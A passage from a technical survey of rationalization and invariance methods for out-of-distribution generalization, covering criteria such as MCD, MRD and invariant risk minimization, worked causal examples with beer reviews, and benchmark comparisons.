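| Source of the figures | Test | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization | DIR | CIGA | LECI |
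|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Motifs, b = 0.9 | 33.61 | 35.12 | 39.87 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Motifs, b = 0.9 | 49.64 | 45.68 | 41.90 | 63.41 | – |
| Gui and colleagues | Motifs, new bases | 60.93 | 64.94 | 34.39 | 37.81 | 84.56 |
| Chen and colleagues | DrugOOD, assay split | 71.79 | 72.12 | 68.25 | 73.17 | – |
| Gui and colleagues | DrugOOD, assay split | 72.18 | 72.69 | 69.70 | 70.54 | 73.45 |
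| Gui and colleagues | HIV, new core structures | 70.37 | 70.89 | 68.59 | 71.47 | 74.43 |

In every row of the table, the best method is the one its source introduced. DIR beat ordinary training in its own paper but did worse in all five later comparisons. CIGA beat ordinary training on the assay split in its own paper but did worse when Gui and colleagues ran the test. The networks and settings differ between papers, and researchers usually tune their own method most carefully, so the ranking is uncertain. The differences are also much smaller on molecules than on motifs. On the assay split, Chen and colleagues' ordinary model scored 85.56 when the training and test molecules came from the same distribution, so CIGA recovered only about a tenth of the score lost to the distribution shift.

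The scores from Gui and colleagues also depend on which validation data they used to choose each model's settings. For the scores in the table, they used graphs from outside the training distribution. When they used molecules from the training distribution instead, the HIV score fell from 71.47 to 66.25 for CIGA and from 68.59 to 65.84 for DIR, but only from 74.43 to 74.04 for LECI. Someone without environment labels usually has only validation data from the training distribution, so the lower scores are more realistic for CIGA and DIR.

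## Can spurious features be excluded without environments?

Four methods for text use no recorded, inferred or artificial environments. They keep the selector and the predictor but change the rule for choosing a rationale. In their 2023 paper on d-separation, Liu and colleagues argue for avoiding environments because dividing the data requires prior knowledge of the spurious features and can expose only the features that someone had in mind when dividing it.

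### A spurious feature with a hidden cause

Liu and colleagues use an example with two sentences of a beer review, one on smell and one on taste. A hidden variable, the reputation of the brand, influences both. The reputation is good for half of the beers, and each sentence agrees with it with probability 0.9. The smell score agrees with the smell sentence with probability 0.9. The taste sentence has no effect on the score, but it still predicts it:

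P(smell favorable | taste favorable) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(score positive | taste favorable) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

The connection runs from the taste sentence back to the brand, then through the smell sentence to the score. Causal inference researchers call this a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the taste sentence.

In the gueuze example, all three sentences predicted the score equally well. Here the true cause is the better predictor, at 0.9 against 0.756, so MMI already ranks it first. But the selector may never learn to choose it. A follow-up paper, *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, points out that a selector starting on irrelevant words can lower its loss by moving to either the causal sentence or the taste sentence. If it moves to the taste sentence, the predictor learns to use taste sentences, and moving again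 may do little to lower the loss.

### Making the complement irrelevant

Liu and colleagues propose the minimum conditional dependence (MCD) criterion. It requires that, given a good rationale Z, the rest of the input W adds no information about the label Y, or Y ⟂ W | Z. This is the invariance condition with W in place of the environment.

The justification uses causal diagrams. Two variables can depend on each other only through a path of arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables d-separates the two if it blocks every such path, and there are two rules for blocking:

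- In a chain (brand → smell sentence → score) or a fork (taste sentence ← brand → smell sentence), putting the middle variable in the set blocks the path.
- Where two arrows meet (smell score → overall verdict ← taste score), the path is blocked from the start. Putting the middle variable or one of its effects in the set opens it.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if the label causes no part of the input, a rationale d-separates the complement from the label exactly when it contains every direct cause of the label. A direct cause left in the complement would have an arrow straight to the label, which nothing could block. Conversely, suppose the rationale contains every direct cause, and consider any path from the complement to the label. If the last arrow points into the label, the path passes through a direct cause, which blocks it because it is in the rationale. If the last arrow points out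 of the label, the path must reach a collider that the rationale has opened to stay open itself, but that collider would be an effect of the label, which the assumption rules out.

The theorem guarantees that the rationale includes the causes, but not that it excludes anything else. Selecting the whole review also meets the condition. As with MMI, only the length limits keep the selection short.

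To measure the dependence, Liu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are the same:

min D(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z)).

One predictor is trained on both the full review and the rationale. The selector is then trained to make the prediction from the rationale match the one from the full review, and it no longer receives a gradient directly from the labels.

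Averaged over reviews, however, this divergence equals H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X). The second term does not depend on the rationale, so minimizing the divergence is the same as minimizing H(Y|Z), which is what MMI does. With exact probabilities, MCD therefore ranks all rationales in the same order as MMI, although Liu and colleagues present it as an alternative. Any improvement must come from training. One plausible reason is that a predictor that also reads full reviews can learn how informative the smell sentence is before the selector has ever picked it. The equivalence is specific to this divergence, but Liu and colleagues got broadly similar scores with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

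### Looking at what remains

The follow-up paper turns the comparison around. Its maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD) criterion removes the rationale and measures how much the prediction from the rest differs from the prediction from the full review:

max D(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|W)).

The main result is that only removing the cause changes the prediction. Removing a spurious feature has no more effect than removing irrelevant words, because the cause remains in both cases. A selector that starts on irrelevant words therefore gains nothing by moving to the taste sentence. The proof rests on the same assumption as MCD, that the causes d-separate everything else from the label.

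The table applies the three criteria to the example, with an irrelevant sentence added. The values are in bits and follow from the probabilities above, but neither paper calculates them.

| Rationale | MMI: uncertainty left (lower is better) | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.469 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Taste | 0.802 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0 |
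| Smell and irrelevant | 0.469 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Smell and taste | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |

For single sentences, MRD scores both taste and irrelevant words at zero, as the paper claims. Once the rationale contains the smell sentence, however, adding the taste sentence raises the score from 0.333 to 0.531, because the text outside the rationale then contains no clue to the label. Adding the irrelevant sentence changes nothing. MCD, by contrast, separates taste from irrelevant words only until the smell sentence is in the rationale. A high limit on rationale length is therefore riskier with MRD than with MCD.

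Both criteria also handle duplicates poorly. If the taste sentence were an exact copy of the smell sentence, either one would satisfy MCD, and removing one of them would leave MRD at zero.

The average MRD score equals H(Y|W) − H(Y|X), so the selector is trained to make the label as hard as possible to guess from the complement. The third network in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* had the same purpose, but there the selector also had to help the predictor, a goal that MRD drops. MRD's predictor trains on full reviews and complements, never on rationales, so predicting from rationales would require training another predictor. The MRD paper reports no prediction accuracy.

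The paper also objects to penalties such as InvRat's because a large λ can obscure the difference between irrelevant words and the true cause. Whether this happens depends on the environments. If brand reputation were recorded and used as the environment, the gap would be 0.32 bits for irrelevant words and 0.12 bits for the taste sentence, so the penalty would discourage the selector from choosing either. The objection holds for the beer environments used by Chang and colleagues, because they balanced positive and negative labels in each one, which removes the gap for irrelevant words.

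### Scoring words by necessity and sufficiency

Zhang and colleagues keep MMI and add a score for each selected word. A word is necessary if the label would have been different without it, and sufficient if adding it would produce the label. For a review x with selection z and label y, their score for word j is the probability that both hold, with the other selections fixed:

CPNSⱼ = P(Y = y if word j stays, and Y ≠ y if its selection is reversed | X = x).

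Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same review, so the score needs assumptions. Two of them are standard in causal inference. The label under the observed selection must be the one in the data, and the text must contain everything that affects both the selection and the label. Zhang and colleagues prove that the score is then at least

max(0, P(y | word j kept) − P(y | word j dropped)).

If reversing a correct selection also can never produce the correct label, the difference is the exact score. They doubt that this condition holds during training, so they use the lower bound.

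The predictor supplies both probabilities. For each review, the method randomly samples some of the selected words, drops them one at a time, and rewards the selector when the predicted probability of the true label falls. Testing every combination of r words would mean testing 2ʳ − 1 alternatives, so the method scores single words and combines their scores with a geometric mean.

In the brand example, with both sentences favorable, the smell sentence alone scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the taste sentence alone scores 0.256. If the rationale contains both, dropping the taste sentence changes nothing, so it correctly scores zero. But two phrases that express the same judgment of the smell would also each score close to zero, because dropping one leaves the other in place. The score also depends on what the predictor has learned, because dropping a spurious word lowers the probability too if the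 predictor relies on that word.

### Adjusting for the hidden cause

If the brand's reputation were known, there would be a direct solution. The backdoor adjustment estimates what would happen if someone set a variable X by hand, written do(X), by averaging over the hidden cause U:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) P(U = u), summed over the values u.

For the taste sentence this gives 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5, which correctly shows no effect. For the smell sentence it gives 0.9. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) states that the adjustment variables must block every path that enters X through an arrow, and that none of them may be an effect of X.

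Yue and colleagues build interventional rationalization on this formula. They assume that a hidden context influences the input, the rationale and the label. Since they cannot observe it, they use the set of possible labels in its place:

P(M | do(X)) = Σ P(M | X, cᵢ) P(cᵢ), summed over the classes i.

M is the mask, cᵢ is a vector representing class i, and P(cᵢ) is the share of that class in the data. To save computation, they approximate the sum by adding a weighted average of the class vectors to each word's representation. They do the same in the predictor, because the selector has to include other words when the length limit exceeds the length of the true rationale.

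This substitution is the weak point because, in Yue and colleagues' own causal diagram, the input influences the rationale and the rationale influences the label. The label is therefore an effect of the input and fails the second condition for an adjustment. The method also never compares reviews that share a brand or any other context. Yue and colleagues found that rationales for appearance got worse when they replaced the true class shares, about 20 positive reviews for each negative one, with equal shares. Class frequencies evidently help the model, but this does not make them a substitute for the hidden cause.

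The method needs separate classes, so it does not work for numerical ratings. On film reviews, its F1 was 35.7, compared with 28.3 for InvRat. Yue and colleagues also used the method to predict charges from the facts of criminal cases. It was correct in 89.4% of cases, compared with 85.4% for InvRat. Three annotators with a background in law and computer science gave its rationales for 100 cases an average rating of 4.29 out of 5. InvRat's rationales averaged 3.57, and passages extracted by the 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 4.14.

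Another option is to change the training data. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on earlier work by Plyler, Green and Chi, who add edited copies of the training texts to make the spurious feature less informative. If every review gets a copy with the smell sentence reversed, the label flipped and the taste sentence unchanged, each taste sentence appears once with each label and no longer predicts it. But this requires knowing in advance which sentence to reverse, because reversing the taste sentence instead would stop the smell sentence from predicting the label.

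### Scores on beer and hotel reviews

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* has the fullest comparison. Each table cell gives F1 scores against human markings for rationales that cover about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text.

| Test | MMI baseline | InvRat | Interventional | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 / 73.5 / 70.3 | 36.2 / 62.8 / 53.4 | 54.6 / 68.6 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 82.3 / 73.4 | 65.7 / 84.1 / 73.5 |
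| Beer, aroma | 43.5 / 67.7 / 53.9 | 40.1 / 37.5 / 33.8 | 51.1 / 52.8 / 49.6 | 65.8 / 72.8 / 60.4 | 68.1 / 73.6 / 61.2 |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 / 47.0 / 34.0 | 39.5 / 33.5 / 32.3 | 40.2 / 36.4 / 32.8 | 53.1 / 50.5 / 42.9 | 63.5 / 54.1 / 43.0 |
| Hotel, location | 51.4 / 47.0 / 28.2 | – | 36.4 / 32.9 / 28.1 | 52.7 / 47.3 / 34.8 | 54.4 / 48.6 / 39.5 |
| Hotel, service | 43.1 / 40.4 / 21.1 | – | 32.4 / 31.7 / 28.7 | 44.7 / 41.4 / 32.5 | 46.3 / 44.0 / 35.8 |
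| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 / 30.1 / 23.2 | – | 33.4 / 31.3 / 26.4 | 35.9 / 30.8 / 25.5 | 36.6 / 31.7 / 28.9 |

The MMI baseline, MCD and MRD were run with matching settings, but the beer scores for InvRat and interventional rationalization come from Yue and colleagues, who trained smaller networks on the unbalanced reviews. The other runs used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. This difference in balance may also explain part of the baseline's improvement between papers. For appearance at 10%, MCD leads MMI by 40.3 points with the old baseline and 3.9 points with the new one.

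MCD beats the MMI baseline in all 18 comparisons, but its lead is less than two points in seven of them. Its largest lead is 22.3 points, for aroma at 10%, where the standard deviation over five runs was 21.7 points for the baseline and 0.8 for MCD. For hotel service at 30%, the lead was 11.4 points and the baseline's standard deviation was 11.9. These results are roughly what one would expect if the same rationale is best under both criteria and MMI training sometimes fails to find it.

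MRD has the highest F1 in every row of the table and at every length, although NIR, which the table omits, scored higher on hotel cleanliness at 10% (37.6). For beer, MRD's advantage over MCD nearly disappears at 30%. The markings cover only 12% to 19% of those reviews, so a 30% selection has room for extra sentences, and MRD's tendency to select taste sentences could lower its score. But the hotel reviews do not fit this explanation, since MRD's advantage there is largest at 30%.

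Interventional rationalization scores below the MMI baseline in six of the nine hotel comparisons, and differences in class balance between papers cannot explain this result.

Zhang and colleagues used BERT and the cleaned beer reviews, so their scores belong in a separate comparison. With a penalty for scattered words, their method had an F1 of 39.0 for appearance, 49.1 for aroma and 38.1 for palate, which is 2.3, 15.9 and 6.2 points above InvRat. Without that penalty, it scored 36.9 on hotel location, compared with 34.0 for the MMI baseline. In the test with planted punctuation, it selected 37.9% of the marks for aroma and 3.0% for palate, slightly fewer than InvRat. Its F1 in that test was 37.8 for aroma and 23.8 for palate. Folded rationalization reached 42.7 and 34.7 after Zhang and colleagues lowered its learning rate, but this greatly reduced its accuracy.

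The follow-up paper also reports MRD with BERT, at 54.6 for appearance and 55.1 for aroma. It compares these with Zhang and colleagues' published scores, but describes its own beer data as the original reviews, not the cleaned ones. The choice of network can matter more than the criterion. On reviews with weaker correlations between aspects, switching from a recurrent network to BERT lowered the MMI baseline's F1 for appearance from 72.3 to 14.7, while MCD's rose from 80.1 to 87.1. Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the settings.

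### What if the score shapes the text?

The theorem behind MCD assumes that the label causes no part of the input. Liu and colleagues argue that this holds because people collect the texts before annotators label them, and nobody edits the texts afterwards. That fits tweets that outsiders label as toxic, but not BeerAdvocate, where the reviewers themselves gave the scores. Annotators marked passages in the test reviews but did not supply the scores. A reviewer may settle on a score and then write a closing verdict to match, like the summary in the gueuze review.

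Suppose the brand example also contains such a verdict, which agrees with the smell score with probability 0.9. The criteria then give these values in bits:

| Rationale | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.211 | 0.137 |
| Taste | 0.544 | 0 |
| Verdict | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Smell and verdict | 0 | 0.544 |

When the rationale can contain two sentences, MCD keeps the verdict, because it still helps predict the score given the smell sentence. When it can contain only one, MCD ranks the smell sentence and the verdict equally. MRD selects the verdict, because the taste sentence partly makes up for removing the smell sentence, but nothing that remains makes up for removing the verdict.

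The other two methods do not solve this. A favorable smell sentence and a favorable verdict each raise the probability of a positive score from 0.5 to 0.9, so Zhang and colleagues' measure is 0.4 for both. Adjusting for the true brand reputation would give 0.82 for a favorable verdict, even though rewriting the verdict would not change the score.

Liu and colleagues list some exceptions themselves, including the colored digits, where researchers choose the color to match the label. The planted punctuation is another such exception. Liu and colleagues note that half of the theorem still holds. A rationale that d-separates the complement from the label contains all the direct causes, though it may also contain effects.

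The proof also assumes, without listing it, that the last variable before the label on any path is part of the input. The taster's unrecorded impression is not part of the input, so no choice of sentences on smell is guaranteed to make the rest of the review irrelevant.

### When environments are worth their cost

The probabilities in the example with the verdict would be the same if the verdict caused the score and the score caused the smell sentence, so no criterion that uses only reviews and scores can distinguish the two cases. If brand reputation were recorded, a criterion that also used it could distinguish them. The smell sentence has no gap between good and bad brands, while the verdict and the taste sentence each have a gap of 0.12 bits, about 70 times the gap of the closing summary in the gueuze example.

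Environments are therefore most useful when the label may have shaped the text, or when a spurious feature predicts the label as well as the real evidence does. They are easy to obtain if the data already include a brand, a hospital or a date that meets the conditions for an environment. Reconstructing them, as Zhang and colleagues did by estimating missing aspect scores, takes more work and carries errors in the estimates over into the environments.

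If people other than the writers labeled the finished texts, and the real evidence is also the best predictor, better training may be enough to exclude spurious features. The hotel reviews seem close to this case. Liu and colleagues describe them as less affected by correlations between aspects, and at 10% and 20% sparsity the MMI baseline is within two points of MCD on all three hotel aspects.

As in the gueuze example, recording the brands would still not exclude the smell sentence and the verdict as a pair. Excluding the pair would require something like a second website where reviewers write the closing summary before they give the scores.

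## When does the invariance condition pick the wrong features?

Any relation that stays the same across the recorded training environments satisfies the invariance condition, so the condition fails if a spurious relation is stable there or if the true one is not. Most of the theory on these failures concerns invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a gradient. InvRat instead penalizes the entropy gap between two predictors, so only some of the results apply to it.

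### Environments that hardly differ

Suppose a rationale can contain either a planted punctuation mark or the one sentence that determines the label. Both labels are equally common. The sentence agrees with the label in 75% of reviews in both environments, and the mark agrees with the label in 85% of reviews on average. The table shows how the outcome depends on the difference between the environments. Its last column uses a standard significance test at the 5% level that should succeed 80% of the time.

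| Agreement of the mark with the label in each environment | Gap for the mark (bits) | λ above which InvRat picks the sentence | Reviews per environment needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 95% | 0.061 | 3.3 | 46 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.014 | 14 | 200 |
| 84% and 86% | 0.0006 | 360 | 5,000 |
| 85% and 85% | 0 | none | no number is enough |

Halving the difference in the mark's reliability between the two environments reduces the gap to about a quarter of its size. If the mark is equally reliable in both, it has no gap and a lower loss than the sentence (0.61 bits instead of 0.81), so InvRat picks it at every λ.

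Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, varied this difference for invariant risk minimization on text, also around an average of 85%. With no difference, the method reduced to ordinary training. As the difference grew, accuracy tended to rise on test data where the spurious relation was reversed.

Small samples also produce false gaps for stable features. With 1,000 reviews in total, the sentence's false gap would average about 0.0014 bits, more than twice the true gap of a mark that agrees in 84% and 86% of reviews. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) changed the probabilities in a three-environment example by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. When they then required the gradient to be exactly zero, the only predictor left was one that ignores its input. A penalty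 with a moderate λ tolerates such noise, but λ can safely increase only as the sample grows.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculate how many environments a linear model needs. In their setup, the label is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Each input mixes stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, with d unstable ones, whose averages for each label depend on the environment. All features have normally distributed noise, and data is unlimited.

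If there are more than d environments, every useful linear representation that meets the condition contains only stable features, apart from special coincidences. If there are d or fewer and their averages are linearly independent, some representation that includes unstable features also meets the condition and predicts the training labels better than the stable features alone.

For example, take two unstable features, U and V, each with a noise variance of 1. In one environment, U averages 2 for positive labels and −2 for negative ones, while V averages 1 and −1. In the other environment, these averages are swapped. The sum of U and V averages 3 and −3 in both, so its relation to the label looks invariant. A classifier that uses only this sum is wrong 1.7% of the time, while one that uses a stable feature with averages of 1 and −1 is wrong 15.9% of the time. If U's and V's relations to the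 label both reverse in new data, the classifier that uses the sum is wrong 98.3% of the time. A third environment in which U and V both average 1 and −1 would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average 2 and −2 there.

This result does not directly apply to InvRat, because a mask can keep or hide features but cannot add them. If the selector keeps both U and V, the environment-aware predictor can give more weight to U in one environment and to V in the other, which creates a gap.

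Something similar can still happen when the selector chooses different words in different reviews. The gueuze review uses "earthy" in both the palate sentence and the closing summary. Suppose such words agree with the smell score 90% of the time in palate sentences and 80% in summaries for one brand, and 80% in palate sentences and 90% in summaries for another. A selector that chooses each sentence half the time gets 85% agreement for both brands. If positive and negative scores are equally common and the predictor can't tell which sentence a word came from, this rationale passes the invariance condition.

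Kamath and colleagues reach a more favorable result for inputs with a finite number of values. If the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment, meaning one that can be written as a power series near every point, then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. But if the function is only continuous, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because a relation can be constant over the training range and change outside it.

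The kind of environment can matter more than the number of environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added an environment to the colored digits. Accuracy on the reversed test remained far below the typical level when the added environment had the usual relation between color and label, but came much closer to that level when the relation was reversed.

### Invariant only on familiar data

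Rosenfeld and colleagues also allow the features to combine nonlinearly. They construct a model that uses only stable features for inputs near the training environments and all features for other inputs. In the cow example, this model ignores the background when it is a pasture or desert but uses it when it is a beach.

This is almost impossible to detect during training. With 100 unstable features, the formula allows a model that differs from the true invariant predictor on at most about four training examples in a million. But in a sufficiently distant environment, the same model behaves like an ordinarily trained one on nearly all inputs. If the unstable relations are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong at least about 97% of the time.

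The argument also applies to InvRat. The selector reads the whole review, so it could pick the smell sentence in familiar reviews and the palate sentence in unfamiliar ones. If only four training reviews in a million were unfamiliar, knowing the environment could reduce the average uncertainty about the label by at most about four millionths of a bit.

The result shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the model can memorize them. Reviews of different beers share most of their vocabulary, which should make memorizing harder. But Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered all the possibilities, ordinary training would probably do just as well.

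### What the gradient penalty misses

The usual version of invariant risk minimization tests whether multiplying all of a model's predictions by one number would lower its loss in any environment. This test is weaker than the invariance condition because overconfident predictions on some inputs can offset underconfident ones on others.

Kamath and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the colored digits. The shape doesn't match the label in 10% of examples in every environment. The color doesn't match the label in 20% of examples in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the square loss of the best predictor under each rule.

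| Rule | Training, color wrong 20% | Training, color wrong 25% | Test, color wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero gradient | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The zero-gradient predictor relies on color even more than the ordinary one does. With labels coded as +1 and −1, when shape and color both indicate +1 in the first environment, it predicts 0.956, while the average label is 0.946. When only shape indicates +1, it predicts 0.294, while the average is 0.385. These errors cancel in the gradient. Adding environments where color is wrong less than 28% of the time would not change this solution, and increasing λ moves the model toward it.

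In experiments with neural networks, the gradient penalty did about as badly as ordinary training, not worse. The predicted failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and color separately.

InvRat does not have this failure. Its aware predictor can learn a separate probability for every combination of rationale and environment, so errors cannot cancel in this way. Kamath and colleagues prove that the full condition, without the restriction to rescaling, identifies the invariant predictors in this problem from any two different environments. But InvRat needs a large enough λ. Shape and color together have a gap of only 0.0012 bits and a loss 0.086 bits lower than shape alone, so InvRat keeps the color unless λ exceeds about 75.

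Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, fix the gradient method by also penalizing differences in loss between environments. In the table, this penalizes the zero-gradient predictor, which has losses of 0.15 and 0.17, but not the invariant one, which has 0.18 in both. Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that the two penalties together recover the invariant predictors in this kind of problem, although the extra penalty makes tuning harder.

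Another of Kamath and colleagues' examples does affect InvRat. It has two features, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Each feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but the two combined do not. A value of 0 gives no information about the label. One feature is 0 in a third of cases in every environment, while the other's share of zeros varies. If the varying feature is 0 in 13% of training cases, its loss is 0.943 bits and the steady feature's is 0.956, so InvRat picks the varying one. In an environment where that feature is 0 in 93% of cases, its loss rises to 0.996. This can happen because the invariance condition requires a rationale to have the same relation to the label in every environment, but not to be informative equally often.

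### When the true feature looks unstable

Chang and colleagues assume that the environment has no direct influence on the label. Suppose instead that two websites label film reviews, one carefully and one carelessly. The sentence that gives the reviewer's verdict agrees with the label 95% of the time on one site and 75% on the other. A planted mark follows the assigned label 80% of the time on both. If both labels are equally common, the sentence has the lower loss (0.61 bits instead of 0.72), but it has a gap of 0.061 bits. InvRat switches to the mark once λ exceeds 1.8, well below the 10 used in the experiments on toxic tweets.

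*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies cases where the labeling rule differs between environments. It proves that a single model trained on pooled data is then suboptimal, and that a model can do better if it also receives the environment as an input. InvRat trains such a model, the aware predictor, but discards it after training.

The true feature can also look unstable when only the proportions of the labels change. Grunenwald and colleagues classified plot descriptions as thriller or romance, a task where the label influences the text. They note that the method can find stable features in this task only if the share of each genre is the same in every environment. If romances became more common, a genuine clue would become a stronger sign of romance, just as a favorable closing summary became a stronger sign of a positive score in the beer example.

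A hidden cause has a similar effect. In an example from Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where nobody records C₁. The causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1, and the average of C₁ is μ, which depends on the environment. The average of Y is C₂ + μ given C₂, and (3C₂ + X + μ)/2 given both C₂ and X. Both expressions include μ, and the same problem affects X alone, so no set of recorded variables passes. In Zuo and Wang's study of bike sharing, an invariance-based method ended up predicting the same value for every case. InvRat has to select some words, so it would instead pick a rationale that violates the condition.

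### How much accuracy does invariance cost?

An unstable feature can be useful. In the same example, X does not cause Y, but it contains information about the hidden cause. For a model fitted to data with μ = 0, using C₂ alone gives an average squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise with variance v to X, the error of the larger model becomes 1.5 + v/4. Using X is therefore better as long as v is below 2.

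Zuo and Wang's method chooses between such models for each new environment. In training, it learns how summaries of the inputs, such as their variances, relate to each model's error. It can then choose a model using only unlabeled inputs from the new environment, because added noise increases the variance of X. The method beat fixed selections in simulations and two applications, but the gains on census income data were small. It can't work if a harmless shift and a harmful one change the inputs in the same way, and the training environments must include some in which X becomes unreliable.

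Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, prove that if unstable features add information within every environment, the best predictor that uses them has a lower loss in each environment than the best one limited to stable features. But the predictor that uses unstable features must be fitted to each particular environment, which requires labels from it. Without those labels, a model may give the unstable features the wrong weight and do worse than the stable predictor.

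Requiring invariance across more environments can reduce accuracy. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on new data first rose with the number of training environments and then fell. Their condition differs from InvRat's in that it requires the representation to have the same distribution for each label in every environment. Similar reasoning applies to InvRat. A rationale that must be invariant across ten brands must also be invariant across any three of them, so adding brands can only rule out more rationales.

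Grunenwald and colleagues compared invariant risk minimization with ordinary training in nine experiments on text. Invariant risk minimization was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate on familiar data and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the spurious relation was reversed. Their paired figures imply that the two methods would be equally accurate if between 4% (in one genre experiment) and 36% (in one news experiment) of new data were reversed. These conditions favor invariance, because the researchers built the environments around a known spurious feature. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model.

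The trade-off was less favorable when the spurious feature was itself meaningful. In one experiment, actors' names were added to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually appearing in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%, and overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With λ = 10, overall accuracy rose slightly, to 74.5%, but the model remained much more sensitive to the names than with λ = 100.

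### Do benchmarks favor ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a test suite called DomainBed to compare nine algorithms on out-of-distribution data from seven datasets under uniform conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best results on all seven datasets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all recent methods on DomainBed. For text, Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no consistent benefit with naturally occurring environments, but better results when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias.

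Part of the disagreement with earlier successes comes from how the settings were chosen. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiments on colored digits chose the settings for invariant risk minimization partly by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues chose a model using only the training environments, it had a worse test loss than a predictor that ignores the image. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction–Deduction Entanglement*, report about 10% accuracy on reversed colors for invariant risk minimization, the same as for ordinary training, whereas other studies had reported 59% to 66%. Their own method, which prepares for a range of plausible target distributions, reached 76%.

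One reply is that average accuracy is the wrong measure. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule that is wrong 30% of the time in every environment with one that is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error is only 25%, even though its worst-case error is 50%. On the colored digits, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a worst-case risk of about 0.65 for invariant risk minimization and 0.95 for ordinary training. The invariant model is clearly better by this measure but still far from reliable.

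Another reply is that the benchmarks contain the wrong shifts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examine a common pattern, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data. If spurious features did serious harm in the new data, using them would raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on new data. They conclude that many benchmarks lack such harmful shifts and therefore don't test what they are meant to test.

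Averaging can also hide the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of similar examples in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. In some cases, such a group made up more than half of the test set. Because the method looks for these groups, it shows that the failures exist, but not how often users will encounter them.

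These replies weaken the benchmark results as evidence against invariance, but they don't show that invariance helps with natural shifts. The clearest gains still come from experiments in which researchers knew the spurious feature and made its strength differ between environments. A developer with ordinary metadata, such as beer brands, usually doesn't know whether comparing brands will reveal the spurious feature or whether that feature will become misleading in new data.

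## Do models that predict from rationales cope better with new data?

The benchmark results so far concern models that use the whole input. A model that predicts from a rationale ignores most of the input, which might help on new data even without any invariance condition. Training for invariance might then help further. The gueuze example shows why these two claims need separate tests. Suppose every closing summary in the new reviews contradicts the smell score. A model that predicts from the smell sentence is still right 90% of the time. A model that uses the whole review is right only 45% of the time, because the smell sentence and the summary now usually disagree, and it guesses when they do. A model whose rationale is the summary is always wrong. Predicting from a rationale can therefore be much better or much worse than using the whole input.

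### Adding distracting sentences

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether selecting a rationale protects a model from misleading text that someone adds to the input. They used five tasks:

- FEVER: decide whether a passage supports a claim.
- MultiRC: decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct.
- SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a passage.
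- Beer: predict the appearance score of a beer review.
- Hotel: predict the cleanliness score of a hotel review.

The study compared a BERT model that reads the full text with two rationale models built from BERT. VIB penalizes the selector for passing on too much information, and SPECTRA computes the best-scoring selection within a length limit. The selectors choose whole sentences in the first three tasks and single words in the reviews.

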